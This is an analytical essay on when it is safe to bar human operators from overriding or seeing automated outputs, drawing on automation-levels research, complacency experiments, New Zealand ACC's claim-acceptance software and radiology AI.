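# Human-machine systems that bar people from changing or seeing automated outputs: when they are safe and how they fail

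## What it means to bar people from automated outputs

An automatic transmission picks a car's gears while the driver steers, brakes and watches the road. The driver is not expected to check each gear choice and, with the selector in "drive", can do little to correct one. Driver and gearbox form a human-machine system, in which people and machines together produce a result that neither produces alone. Gear selection is an automated subroutine, a part of the larger task that the machine carries out from input to output. The driver is the operator, the person who works alongside the automation while it runs, as distinct from the engineers who designed the gearbox, the mechanics who maintain it and the car's owner.

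Designers can apply the same pattern to much more serious tasks, including official decisions about people. They split the task, give one part to a machine and keep the operator out of that part. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) defends this approach in general terms, arguing that people are poor at checking a machine that is nearly always right, so a good design should not depend on their checking it. The obvious worry is that the machine will sometimes be wrong and nobody will be there to correct it.

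### Lockout and concealment

A lockout is a design that prevents the operator from overriding a machine, which means replacing or cancelling its output, while concealment prevents the operator from seeing that output. The two often occur together. For example, a pacemaker's wearer can neither see nor cancel each pulse. But a designer can use either one alone.

Some cars have a breath-testing device that stops a driver who has drunk too much from starting the engine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gives it as an example of a sensible limit on human control (Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). The driver can see the refusal but cannot override it, so this is lockout without concealment. The Boeing 737 MAX had roughly the reverse, concealment without lockout. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Pilots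 could switch to manual override, but Shneiderman recounts that the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to make the switch. Strictly speaking, Boeing hid the system's existence more than its outputs, since a crew could watch the trim wheels turn, but the override was still of little use to pilots who did not know there was a system to override.

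A lockout also applies to particular people, so an organisation can forbid its staff to change an automated output and still keep the power to adjust or withdraw the system. New Zealand's accident-compensation agency, for instance, sets the score above which its software accepts a claim, though its staff do not interfere with the acceptances. Zerilli and colleagues hold that a human-machine system should always be under effective human control, meaning that its operators can correct or abort it in time to avert the worst. They also want designs that keep people from interfering with the machine. These demands conflict if they apply to the same person, but both can be met if someone other than the operator has the power to stop the system, although the paper does not say this explicitly.

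An organisation may also go a long time without using a power it keeps for itself. The same paper mentions a system in Washington, D.C., that had been in use since 2004 and ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group that reported the case, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system.

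### Where lockout sits on the scale of automation

Engineers have had a vocabulary for some of this since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of underwater vehicles, proposed a ten-step scale running from full human control to full automation. Read for what an operator may do and see, the version that Shneiderman reproduces comes out like this:

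| Level | What the computer does | Can the operator stop the action? | Does the operator learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator does everything | Yes |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes within a limited time | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | No | Yes, afterwards |
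| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator if asked | No | On request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if it so decides | No | Sometimes |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | No | Not guaranteed |

Lockout starts at level 7, although the wording of that level rules out only a veto before the action and leaves open whether the operator may undo it later. A clerk who can reverse an automatic refusal the morning after learning of it still has an override.

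From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in what the human is told. The scale therefore mixes two properties that a designer ought to choose separately, and it has no level for the 737 MAX, where an override existed but the pilots did not know about the system. Versions of the scale also differ at the top. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reproduces one whose highest level is a computer that carries out the task and decides whether to tell the human, which is level 9 in the table above.

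A divided task fits the scale badly for another reason. If a machine settles one part of a case alone and an official settles the rest unaided, the first part is at level 7 or higher and the second is at level 1. A single level for the whole case, such as 5, would describe neither part.

In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank never meant the scale to guide design. They wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Shneiderman quotes him remarking in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. As recently as 2025, *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* used the ten levels to sort data-analysis software in which person and computer both take the initiative. It found only five of the levels in use, the highest being the one at which software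 acts on its own and informs the human.

Shneiderman's remedy is to put human control and automation on separate axes. He places airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators in the region of high automation and low human control because they must act before any person could. Automatic transmissions also belong there, in his view, because their task is well understood and predictable. His acceptance of lockout in these cases carries some weight because he is otherwise a critic of machine autonomy, and wants high human control alongside high automation for complex and poorly understood tasks. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, divides the single label further. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who may override the system and is accountable for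 it.

### Why monitoring fails

The argument for barring people starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not think how to automate, and he may get little support for them. One of these tasks is watching the automation. *Supervisory Control Systems* (US National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

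Zerilli and colleagues sort the trouble with such jobs into four difficulties, which they call problems of capacity, attention, attitude and currency.

People may lack the capacity to check automated decisions. Bainbridge reasoned that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, weighing more factors against more exact criteria. A person monitoring the computer cannot follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for that decision, so it is unclear on what grounds the monitor should prefer her own view when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Zerilli and colleagues give the example of high-frequency trading, where the system may execute many more trades while a person diagnoses a fault. The argument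 is weaker where the monitor knows something that the machine does not. For example, a clerk may see that a form names the wrong person without having to match the machine's calculations.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This evidence applies most directly to control rooms and cockpits. Applying the half-hour limit to officials who must open and read every recommendation would require further evidence, because their job is different.

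The difficulty that most interests Zerilli and colleagues is the operator's attitude. Once a machine has been right for long enough, operators begin to treat it as infallible. The poor monitoring that results is called automation complacency. In a related problem, automation bias, the operator follows the machine's output in place of other available evidence, sometimes including her own senses. Zerilli and colleagues use "the control problem" to mean the general tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident before a reliable machine, whereas AI safety researchers use the phrase to mean the problem of keeping advanced AI under human control. In the research that Zerilli and colleagues review, experts are as susceptible as novices and training does little to help. Much of their argument rests on two further findings, that complacency gets worse when the operator has other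 manual work competing for her attention and that it lessens when the machine is visibly less reliable.

Operators' skills decay without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long stretch of monitoring, the expert may have become a novice again. Bainbridge added that operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that their staff had acquired under manual control and that the next generation would lack.

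A lockout deals with the first three difficulties by ending the operator's job of monitoring the part of the task it covers. It probably makes the fourth worse, because operators who never make a decision get no practice at it. That is tolerable only where nobody will need the skill again or where someone else stays in practice.

### The three options

Zerilli and colleagues propose working around complacency, which they do not believe anyone can cure. They see three ways to do this for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions.

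An organisation can use a tool so obviously fallible that nobody relies on it. Such a tool can still be useful, according to the paper, because it may draw on information that a person lacks, as when software mines a large database to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The judge and the software then work on the same question by different routes, and the judge still has to decide it, so a lockout would make no sense. The paper recommends caution even here, because complacency may return unnoticed as the tool improves. It also counts "catch trials" under this option, meaning errors that the organisation plants to keep monitors alert, since these secretly make a good system less reliable. Bainbridge had considered artificially raising the computer's failure rate and thought it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

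An organisation can also wait to use a machine until it can do the whole task with near-perfect reliability. People will still be complacent, but there will be almost no errors for them to miss. According to a 2019 paper, autonomous vehicles were nowhere near this reliable, while automatic transmissions and first-generation cruise control already were.

They favour dividing the task between the machine and the operator. Suppose a decision D is made up of four smaller decisions, d0 to d3. The machine decides d3, while the operator concentrates on d0, d1 and d2 and essentially ignores d3. They describe this operator as "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", and perhaps in many cases from knowing what those outputs are.

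Division helps, on the paper's account, only if the machine is near-perfect at d3. Suppose it gets d3 right 98 times in 100 and the two errors could do serious harm. Somebody must then look for those errors, and that person is again monitoring a machine that is almost always right, however small the machine's share of the work. The paper's example is border control, where electronic gates check passports while officers and sniffer dogs handle the rest. Officers can become complacent about the passport gate because it is mostly reliable, however small a part of the border it covers, and their other duties may make matters worse by drawing their attention away from it. Division does improve the chance of finding software good enough to leave alone, since a narrow task is easier to automate well than a broad one.

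This reasoning shows that a near-perfect machine needs no monitor, but it does not by itself show that the operator must be unable to intervene. The only support given for that stronger claim is a brief remark that human interference tends to introduce errors. There is no separate argument for concealment, and it is hard to see what a driver would gain from losing the gear indicator on the dashboard. Bainbridge cautioned that the human being must know which tasks the computer is dealing with, and how. A design can meet that condition while hiding individual outputs, as long as the operator understands the division of labour. She also doubted that it was enough to assign people and machines the tasks each does best, because this neglects how the two work together and how the operator maintains skill and motivation.

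Others start from the opposite presumption. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, puts the user in control and the automation in a "subservient role". The chapter permits automation only where it improves performance without reducing human involvement. A strict reading of that rule would exclude most lockouts. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability for designers to eliminate, because few of their usual solutions would work without that variation. By the same reasoning, a lockout blocks good interventions as well as bad ones, so its designer needs some idea of how many of each to expect.

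Two of the proposal's principles are also in tension. Besides clear separation, it recommends that people and machines hand tasks back and forth where this helps, partly to keep human skills alive. According to the proposal, such handovers work only when the two are almost equally proficient, with the machine perhaps slightly ahead. But a machine that qualifies for a lockout should be far ahead. Designers will therefore usually have to choose between the two principles for each part of a task, and the proposal allows for such trade-offs.

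Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as one standard for locking people out, and they put no number on it. But a system can outperform people and still make many errors. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, and they suggest that case prediction is arguably approaching their standard. The software is a candidate for lockout if the test is "better than human", but with one prediction in four wrong, it looks more like the plainly fallible tool of their first option, which a person should keep questioning.

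## Choosing which part of a task the machine can do alone

Zerilli and colleagues propose dividing a task so that people decide d0 to d2 and the machine decides d3. Reliability is not enough to justify this division, because a machine may be nearly perfect at a job that can't be cleanly separated from the work around it. They say less about how to recognise a part that can safely be d3. Four tests can help a designer do this before barring anyone from that part.

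### What a separable part looks like

The machine must receive every fact that d3 depends on. Otherwise, a lockout may stop the only person who could correct an error, such as a clerk who sees that a form names the wrong person. Accuracy figures may not reveal that a fact is missing. If the designer measures accuracy on old records that lack the same fact, the machine will look more accurate than it is.

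Someone must also be able to check whether an output of d3 was correct. Otherwise nobody can show that the machine is near-perfect, or notice when it stops being so. An auditor can re-examine the documents of a sample of travellers whom an electronic passport gate let through. But if a parole board keeps a prisoner in prison after a forecast that he would reoffend, nobody can check the forecast, because nobody can see what he would have done if released.

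Because the operator cannot correct d3 on the spot, someone else must be able to correct it later, before the harm becomes permanent. For example, an agency can stop a mistaken payment the next month. Airbags are justified even though a mistaken firing can't be undone, because they act faster than a person could. When a person could act in time, the risk of an irreversible error is a strong reason to let them intervene.

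Finally, the people deciding d0, d1 and d2 must be able to do so without guessing what the machine decided for d3. Whether they can depends on how the decisions combine. If a state admits a traveller only when she passes all four border checks, the rule is D = d0 ∧ d1 ∧ d2 ∧ d3, and a customs officer can search her bag properly without knowing the result at the passport gate. But a judge who weighs a prisoner's risk against his remorse would have to guess the risk score if it were hidden, because how much remorse is enough depends on how high the risk is.

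A part that fails one of these tests may still be worth automating, but the people nearby should keep the power to change the result.

### New Zealand's automatic acceptances

New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, so injured people claim from the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) regardless of who caused the accident. In a technical summary of its new claims system, ACC (2018) reported that its staff processed over two million claims a year by hand and accepted more than 96% of them. About 90% needed no further information. Since September 2018, software has accepted many of these claims by itself.

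Zerilli and colleagues, writing before the system's launch, described three checkpoints. The software first checks that the form is complete and the claimant is eligible. It then matches the accident to a known type, such as a fall or a rugby injury, and finally decides whether the scheme covers the injury. A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to a member of staff. ACC, however, says the second step only fills in fields for statistics and injury prevention and plays no part in the decision on cover.

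The final checkpoint uses two statistical models. One estimates the probability that ACC would accept the claim. It is a logistic regression, a type of model ACC chose partly because staff can trace how each input affected the result. The software looks up a number for each fact on the form, adds the numbers into a score s, and calculates the probability as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The diagnosis affects the score much more than all the other inputs combined. Those inputs are the claimant's age, the delay in filing, the place of the accident, any recently declined claim, certain warning words in the description, and the acceptance record of the clinic or practitioner who filed the form.

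If p exceeds a threshold that ACC sets, the model recommends acceptance. A claim just below the threshold goes to the second model, which scores its complexity, in effect its likely cost. The software accepts the simple, cheap ones because ACC sees no benefit in considering them further. Claims well below the threshold go to staff however simple they are. (In the 2019 paper's version, every claim below the threshold goes through the complexity model.) Fixed business rules then determine the final decision. For example, if a claim lists both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning, the whole claim goes to staff because one of the two diagnoses falls below the threshold.

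A referral passes an unsettled case to a person, who then decides it. ACC built referrals into its calculation. If a diagnosis has fewer than 30 past claims, or fewer than 20 accepted ones, the table gives it a value of −1234.5, which is so low that nothing else on the form can lift the claim over the threshold. Claims for unfamiliar injuries therefore go to a person, even if nobody anticipated those injuries.

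ACC's system divides work by case as well as by part. Here d3 is whether a claim is plainly covered, and the machine either answers yes or passes the whole claim to an official. Because this sorting is automated, an official may never see a claim that the machine wrongly accepts, so much depends on where ACC sets the threshold. Before launch, ACC ran the acceptance model on a tenth of the claims from the last six months of 2016 and counted the diagnoses that ACC had later declined. The last column below is calculated from ACC's counts.

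| Share of eligible diagnoses accepted automatically | Number accepted | Later declined | Rate of later declines in the last tenth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,840 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.14% |
| 80% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.67% |
| 90% | 115,558 | 409 | 1.49% |

Overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 99.98% in the top row to 99.65% in the bottom row. But ACC later declined diagnoses nearly a hundred times as often in the final tenth as in the first, although the first contained only two declined diagnoses. A designer who looks only at the average could move the threshold further than the marginal cases justify.

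### What happened after the launch

ACC began by accepting 70% of non-specialist claims automatically and reached 90% early in 2019, according to an internal review released with its *Your Official Information Act request* (2022). Staff still handle specialist claims, such as those for hearing loss or injuries caused by medical treatment, which make up about 5% of the total. ACC lowered the threshold for automatic acceptance partly because the automatic acceptances had proved accurate, and partly because, at 70%, referrals were putting heavy pressure on the teams that had to decide them.

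In its first year, the system processed 1.18 million claims from filing to acceptance. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour, up from fewer than 20% before. According to a later ACC web page, *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*, 92% of general cover claims are handled automatically.

Staff checked about 650 automatic acceptances a week, and by the October 2019 review they had found 7 wrong ones among 37,000, or 0.02%. If that rate held across all 1.18 million, the software wrongly accepted about 220 claims that year. In most of the errors, the accident described on the form could not have caused the injury. The software could not recognise this, though a person reading the form could. During earlier testing, ACC had come across claims in which the only force was a bodily function, and it added words such as "yawn" to the warning list.

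An ACC staff procedure for one such check instructs staff to judge the acceptance on the information entered at registration. This kind of check can show that the software handled the form correctly, but not that the form was right. The 2016 data come closer to measuring whether the forms were right. At the 90% setting, ACC had later declined 0.35% of the accepted diagnoses, many times the audit's error rate, and it attributed most of those reversals to information that arrived after registration. So the system does well on the test of checkable outputs, but its inputs are complete only in the sense that a clerk with the same form would usually have had no more information.

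### Why it matters that the software can only accept

The software can accept a claim, but only a member of staff can decline one, according to a privacy assessment by ACC. At this stage, the worst the software can do to an applicant is send her claim to a person, which is what happened to every claim before 2018. She waits longer if the software is too cautious, and gets cover she should not have had if it is too generous. Staff can still wrongly refuse her claim, the error that would hurt her most, but the software cannot. Zerilli and colleagues consider this limit the cleverest feature of the design because it turns a potentially high-stakes decision into one with very low stakes.

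The stakes are very low for the applicant, but ACC still has to pay for the claims it wrongly accepts. It spends about NZ$7 billion a year on health care and weekly compensation, and its total spending exceeds what it collects by around NZ$2 billion. One wrongly accepted sprain makes little difference to that budget, and the complexity model is meant to keep the cost of doubtful acceptances low. A fault that admitted a class of uncovered injuries would matter more, because at this volume it could repeat thousands of times before anyone noticed.

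ACC can also revisit an acceptance when new information comes in. That satisfies the test of later correction for ACC, but it may not for the claimant. If she has started treatment because a text message told her that ACC had accepted her claim, a reversal may leave her worse off than if a clerk had refused her at the start.

One-sided authority does not guarantee equal treatment either, since some people get an answer in minutes and others wait for a clerk. ACC left gender and ethnicity out of the models, and its review found that about 90% of claims were accepted automatically for men, women and every ethnic group, with Asian claimants at 92%. But the models still use the clinic's record, so two people with the same injury can wait different lengths of time because of where they were treated.

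### Flagging claims for suspension

ACC has since applied AI to claims it is already paying, where an error can cost an injured person her income. In October 2025 it began a trial of HICO, a tool that uses Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read the files of people receiving weekly compensation for minor injuries such as sprains. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reported from internal documents that the aim was to identify claims that clinical advisors could suspend quickly. The tool flags claims, and staff make the decisions. ACC put it into full use in June 2026, and it had flagged about 2,100 claims by late November.

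HICO would fail the tests for working alone. The first version flagged roughly 80% of the claims it examined as candidates for suspension, and staff who checked them found false positives. ACC settled on a third version that flags about half. In the trial, clinical advisors recommended suspension for 23.5% of the claims that came through HICO, against about 15% when staff chose the claims themselves. The tool is therefore better at finding files to review, but most of the reviews still ended without a recommendation to suspend. After the rollout, ACC's deputy chief executive Michael Frampton said that half of the flagged claims had led to no change (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*). The other half included both increases in support and suspensions, and Frampton could not say how many of each.

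The human part of this process also depends on the machine's output. ACC told Bradley that HICO makes no recommendations, but in the trial its labels included "suspend", and only claims with that label went to manual review. Staff who referred a claim to a clinical advisor then had to explain why they thought the person's incapacity was unrelated to the covered injury. The higher suspension rate may therefore reflect better selection of claims, a nudge towards suspension, or both. ACC listed over-reliance by staff among the risks.

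The work that ACC left to people also had problems. ACC had expected automatic acceptance to free staff for complex claims, but MBIE's *ACC Performance Review* (2026), the New Zealand business ministry's summary of an outside review, reported inefficient claims management and less effective rehabilitation. It also reported that an earlier change in case management had not worked. Frampton told Walton that ACC had cut its reliance on one-to-one case managers in 2019 and 2020, and had begun hiring hundreds more three years ago. The ministry's summary attributes the problems to management and incentives, and does not suggest that automatic acceptance was at fault.

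### Separate roles in radiology

Radiologists usually use AI as an assistant that marks suspicious areas on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, which they then accept or reject. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argued against making this the standard arrangement. According to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal, they think radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Some disregard its suggestions and others rely on them too heavily. The editorial proposes three ways to give people and software different jobs.

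In the AI-first model, software handles the first stage, for instance by gathering a patient's history from electronic health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and software drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The case-allocation model sorts scans by complexity and clarity, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. A hospital could mix these models. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents.

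Only some of this work suits a lockout. A radiologist who relies on a machine-generated history to read a scan may mistake a scar for a tumour if the software leaves out an old operation. The AI-first model therefore fails the test of independence unless she can open the original record. The doctor-first model does better because she reaches her finding before the software produces anything. But someone still has to check that the drafted report matches her finding, and people do this kind of monitoring badly when the drafts are nearly always right.

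Case allocation is the closest to ACC's system. In the version that Rajpurkar and Topol describe, AI clears normal scans by itself and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This too is one-sided authority, but its errors are more dangerous. A wrong approval by ACC's software gives an applicant money, whereas a scan wrongly cleared as normal means a sick patient goes home without a radiologist having looked at the image. The hospital may not learn of the mistake until symptoms bring the patient back, when it could be too late to correct. To make this arrangement as forgiving of errors as ACC's, a hospital would have to set the threshold so that the software clears only the most clearly normal scans, and have radiologists re-read a sample of them soon afterwards.

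The best-known experimental support for assigning each case to either a person or a machine comes from Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The AI predictions did not uniformly improve diagnosis, largely because the radiologists gave them too little weight and overlooked how far they overlapped with what the radiologists already knew. They calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would be best to assign a case either to a radiologist or to AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The contextual information did improve diagnosis. This suggests that the image does not always contain every fact needed for a diagnosis, which is a risk if software clears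 scans from the image alone.

The editorial is a proposal, and it calls for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. It also predicts that the boundaries between the three models will "often blur" in practice, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports. This is probably realistic, but it weakens the argument for separation, because cases shared by people and software bring back the confusion about trust that separation was supposed to end. The same article notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a company that sells radiology AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the question.

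### The objection that tasks do not come apart

Designers have divided work between people and machines by comparing their strengths since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report making such a comparison. Engineers later called these comparisons MABA-MABA lists, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* objects that these lists hold people to a standard set by machines. Zerilli and colleagues work in the same tradition when they advise that humans should stick to what they do best.

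Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that the method wrongly treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a designer could give one part of a job to a computer and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, which a table of who does what cannot show.

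At a border, an officer who checks a passport by hand also hears the traveller speak, watches her face and has an excuse to ask where she is going. The passport check (d3) and the judgement about smuggling (d1) are separate on paper, but much of what the officer uses for d1 may come from doing d3. An electronic gate could therefore check passports perfectly and still make officers worse at catching smugglers, and nobody would find the cause in the gate's error rate.

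Referral also changes people's jobs. Suppose 4 out of 100 claims deserve refusal, and software correctly accepts 90. A clerk who used to review all 100 now sees only 10, of which 4 deserve refusal. Her work changes from routine approval to a series of hard and often unwelcome decisions. She also sees few ordinary claims to compare with the odd ones. Her instructions are the same, but she may need more time for each case, different training, and some protection against becoming suspicious of everyone.

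Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues develop the objection into a theory of design. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) calls levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for complex human-machine teams, because they neglect how team members depend on one another. Their alternative, set out at length in *Coactive Design* (2014), is to design support for that interdependence. Slides from their institute, IHMC (2017), list three requirements: each partner must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate it (predictability) and influence it (directability).

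A lockout stops the operator from directing the machine, and concealment stops her from observing it. If she faces both, she can rely only on the machine being predictable. On this view, barring people is close to the opposite of good design, because it removes what partners use to notice and correct each other's mistakes.

The test of independence deals with much of this objection, mainly by ruling out the designs to which it applies. If the customs officer's judgement suffers when she no longer handles passports, then d3 was never separate and the design fails. A designer can look for such links before building anything, by giving experienced staff old cases with the material for d3 removed and checking whether their answers to d0, d1 and d2 change. The test of complete inputs covers the reverse case, where the machine needs something that only people know. If a part passes both tests,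 the operator has little reason to observe or direct the machine, at least while it is working properly. The objection is therefore strongest for work such as reading a difficult scan and weaker for a clear-cut claim about a sprained ankle, which is consistent with Johnson and colleagues' focus on complex teams.

The tests do not account for change over time, and here ACC's experience supports Dekker and Woods. When software replaced the clerks who coded accident descriptions, the recorded pattern of causes and activities shifted so far that it disrupted ACC's calculation of the return on its injury-prevention programmes. The coding had seemed an ideal subroutine because it had no effect on anyone's cover. ACC traced the shift to several causes, including categories that it had merged or redefined, years of inconsistent coding by clerks, and software that put too many claims into default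 categories. It had to modify 31 of the 229 coding models and correct the historical data. ACC could repair the damage because it noticed the change within months and the errors could be corrected later. The change caused problems for the analysts who relied on the coding rather than the clerks who used to do it, so a designer who applies the test of independence has to include everyone who uses the output of d3, and apply the test again once the machine is running.

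## Testing whether human checks and overrides help

A person may still check the machine's work on a part of a task that passes all four tests for separation. Before removing that check, a designer should find out whether it improves or worsens the results. That depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the checker corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes.

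### Why a designer needs both rates

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A clerk reviews every claim, corrects 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes 30 of the 980 correct decisions. Her catch rate is 12/20, or 60%, and her false override rate is 30/980, or about 3%. Her review still raises the number of errors from 20 to 38, because she misses 8 and adds 30. The software is right so often that even a low false override rate adds more errors than she corrects.

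A second clerk has become so complacent that she approves everything. Her catch rate and false override rate are both zero, so the 20 errors remain, as they would under a lockout. Complacency therefore makes a check useless but not harmful, except that managers who believe somebody is checking may neglect other safeguards. Evidence of complacency is a reason to stop paying for the check, but not enough to justify a lockout.

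An organisation's records rarely show either rate. A log would show that the first clerk changed 42 decisions, and an auditor might find that 30 of those changes, or 71%, were wrong. That figure is easy to confuse with her false override rate, which is 3%. Simple counts also treat every error as equally bad. If a missed error can kill someone and a false override wastes ten minutes, a check may be worth keeping even if it increases the number of errors.

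### Planting errors and waiting for outcomes

To measure the catch rate, an organisation can plant known errors among the machine's outputs and count how many the checker corrects. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted the fake. The organisation has to stop planted errors from taking effect when the checker misses them. It also has to plant enough of them to estimate the rate with useful precision. If staff catch 40 out of 50, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

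Planting errors to test checkers probably makes the checkers look better than they are. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and unfamiliar kinds may be the hardest to notice. Planting also makes errors more common. If software makes one error in 1,000 cases and the organisation plants five more, staff meet errors six times as often as usual. People find common things more easily than rare ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

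Measuring the false override rate requires a way to tell which of the machine's outputs were correct. Experts can decide a sample of cases afresh, without seeing what the machine or the checker decided, though they may miss the same things as the checker. Evaluators can instead wait and score each override against what happened later. This is more convincing where it is possible, but people usually see only the outcome of the option that was chosen.

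Bail decisions show why it is hard to test whether overrides help. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, and a judge releases 20 of them, 18 of whom return to court as required. If 90% of the whole group would have returned, she did no better than choosing at random, but nobody knows the true rate because the other 80 were in jail. When she jails someone the algorithm would have released, there is no outcome to score. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An analyst might assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed them because of something that is not in the records. The study is supposed to find out whether she has such knowledge, so it can't start by assuming she doesn't.

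An organisation can get around this by selecting some overrides at random, letting the machine's decision stand in those cases, and comparing the results with those of the overrides that took effect. Where that would be unethical, researchers can use the fact that many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have jailed, so her cases give some idea of what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released.

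### What the monitoring experiments found

Most of the direct evidence on how often people catch automation errors comes from flight simulators. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people spent four half-hour sessions steering and managing fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges. When a gauge went wrong, the computer usually corrected it, and the participants had to step in when it didn't.

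*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment with 24 adults, apparently the first of the paper's two. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 for some people and 9 for others. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the computer was not completely reliable. The groups' detection of the computer's failures did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but it did in every later period. After 40 minutes, people whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures, while those whose computer was constant still caught few. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the constant computer improved but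 never caught up.

Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven of 16 malfunctions did no better than people whose computer missed two. This counts against the claim that a visibly worse machine keeps people alert. At least between 56% and 88% reliability, participants seem to have relaxed because the machine was consistent, whether or not it was good. The other experiment in the 1993 paper is just as important for designers. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was.

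These computers failed every few minutes, whereas a machine that qualifies for a lockout might fail once a year. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested something closer to that by having the automation fail only once. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engine task themselves. They were also more likely to notice it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well early and late.

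A different experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), tested what people do when a computer gives advice. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to include the same study. Eighty students flew a simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid was correct on 88, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on 6.

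Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the 6 events that it did not flag. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave. They followed it even though they underestimated its reliability, which suggests that their attitude toward the aid cannot fully explain their behavior. They were also steering continuously, and following the aid took less effort than checking a gauge.

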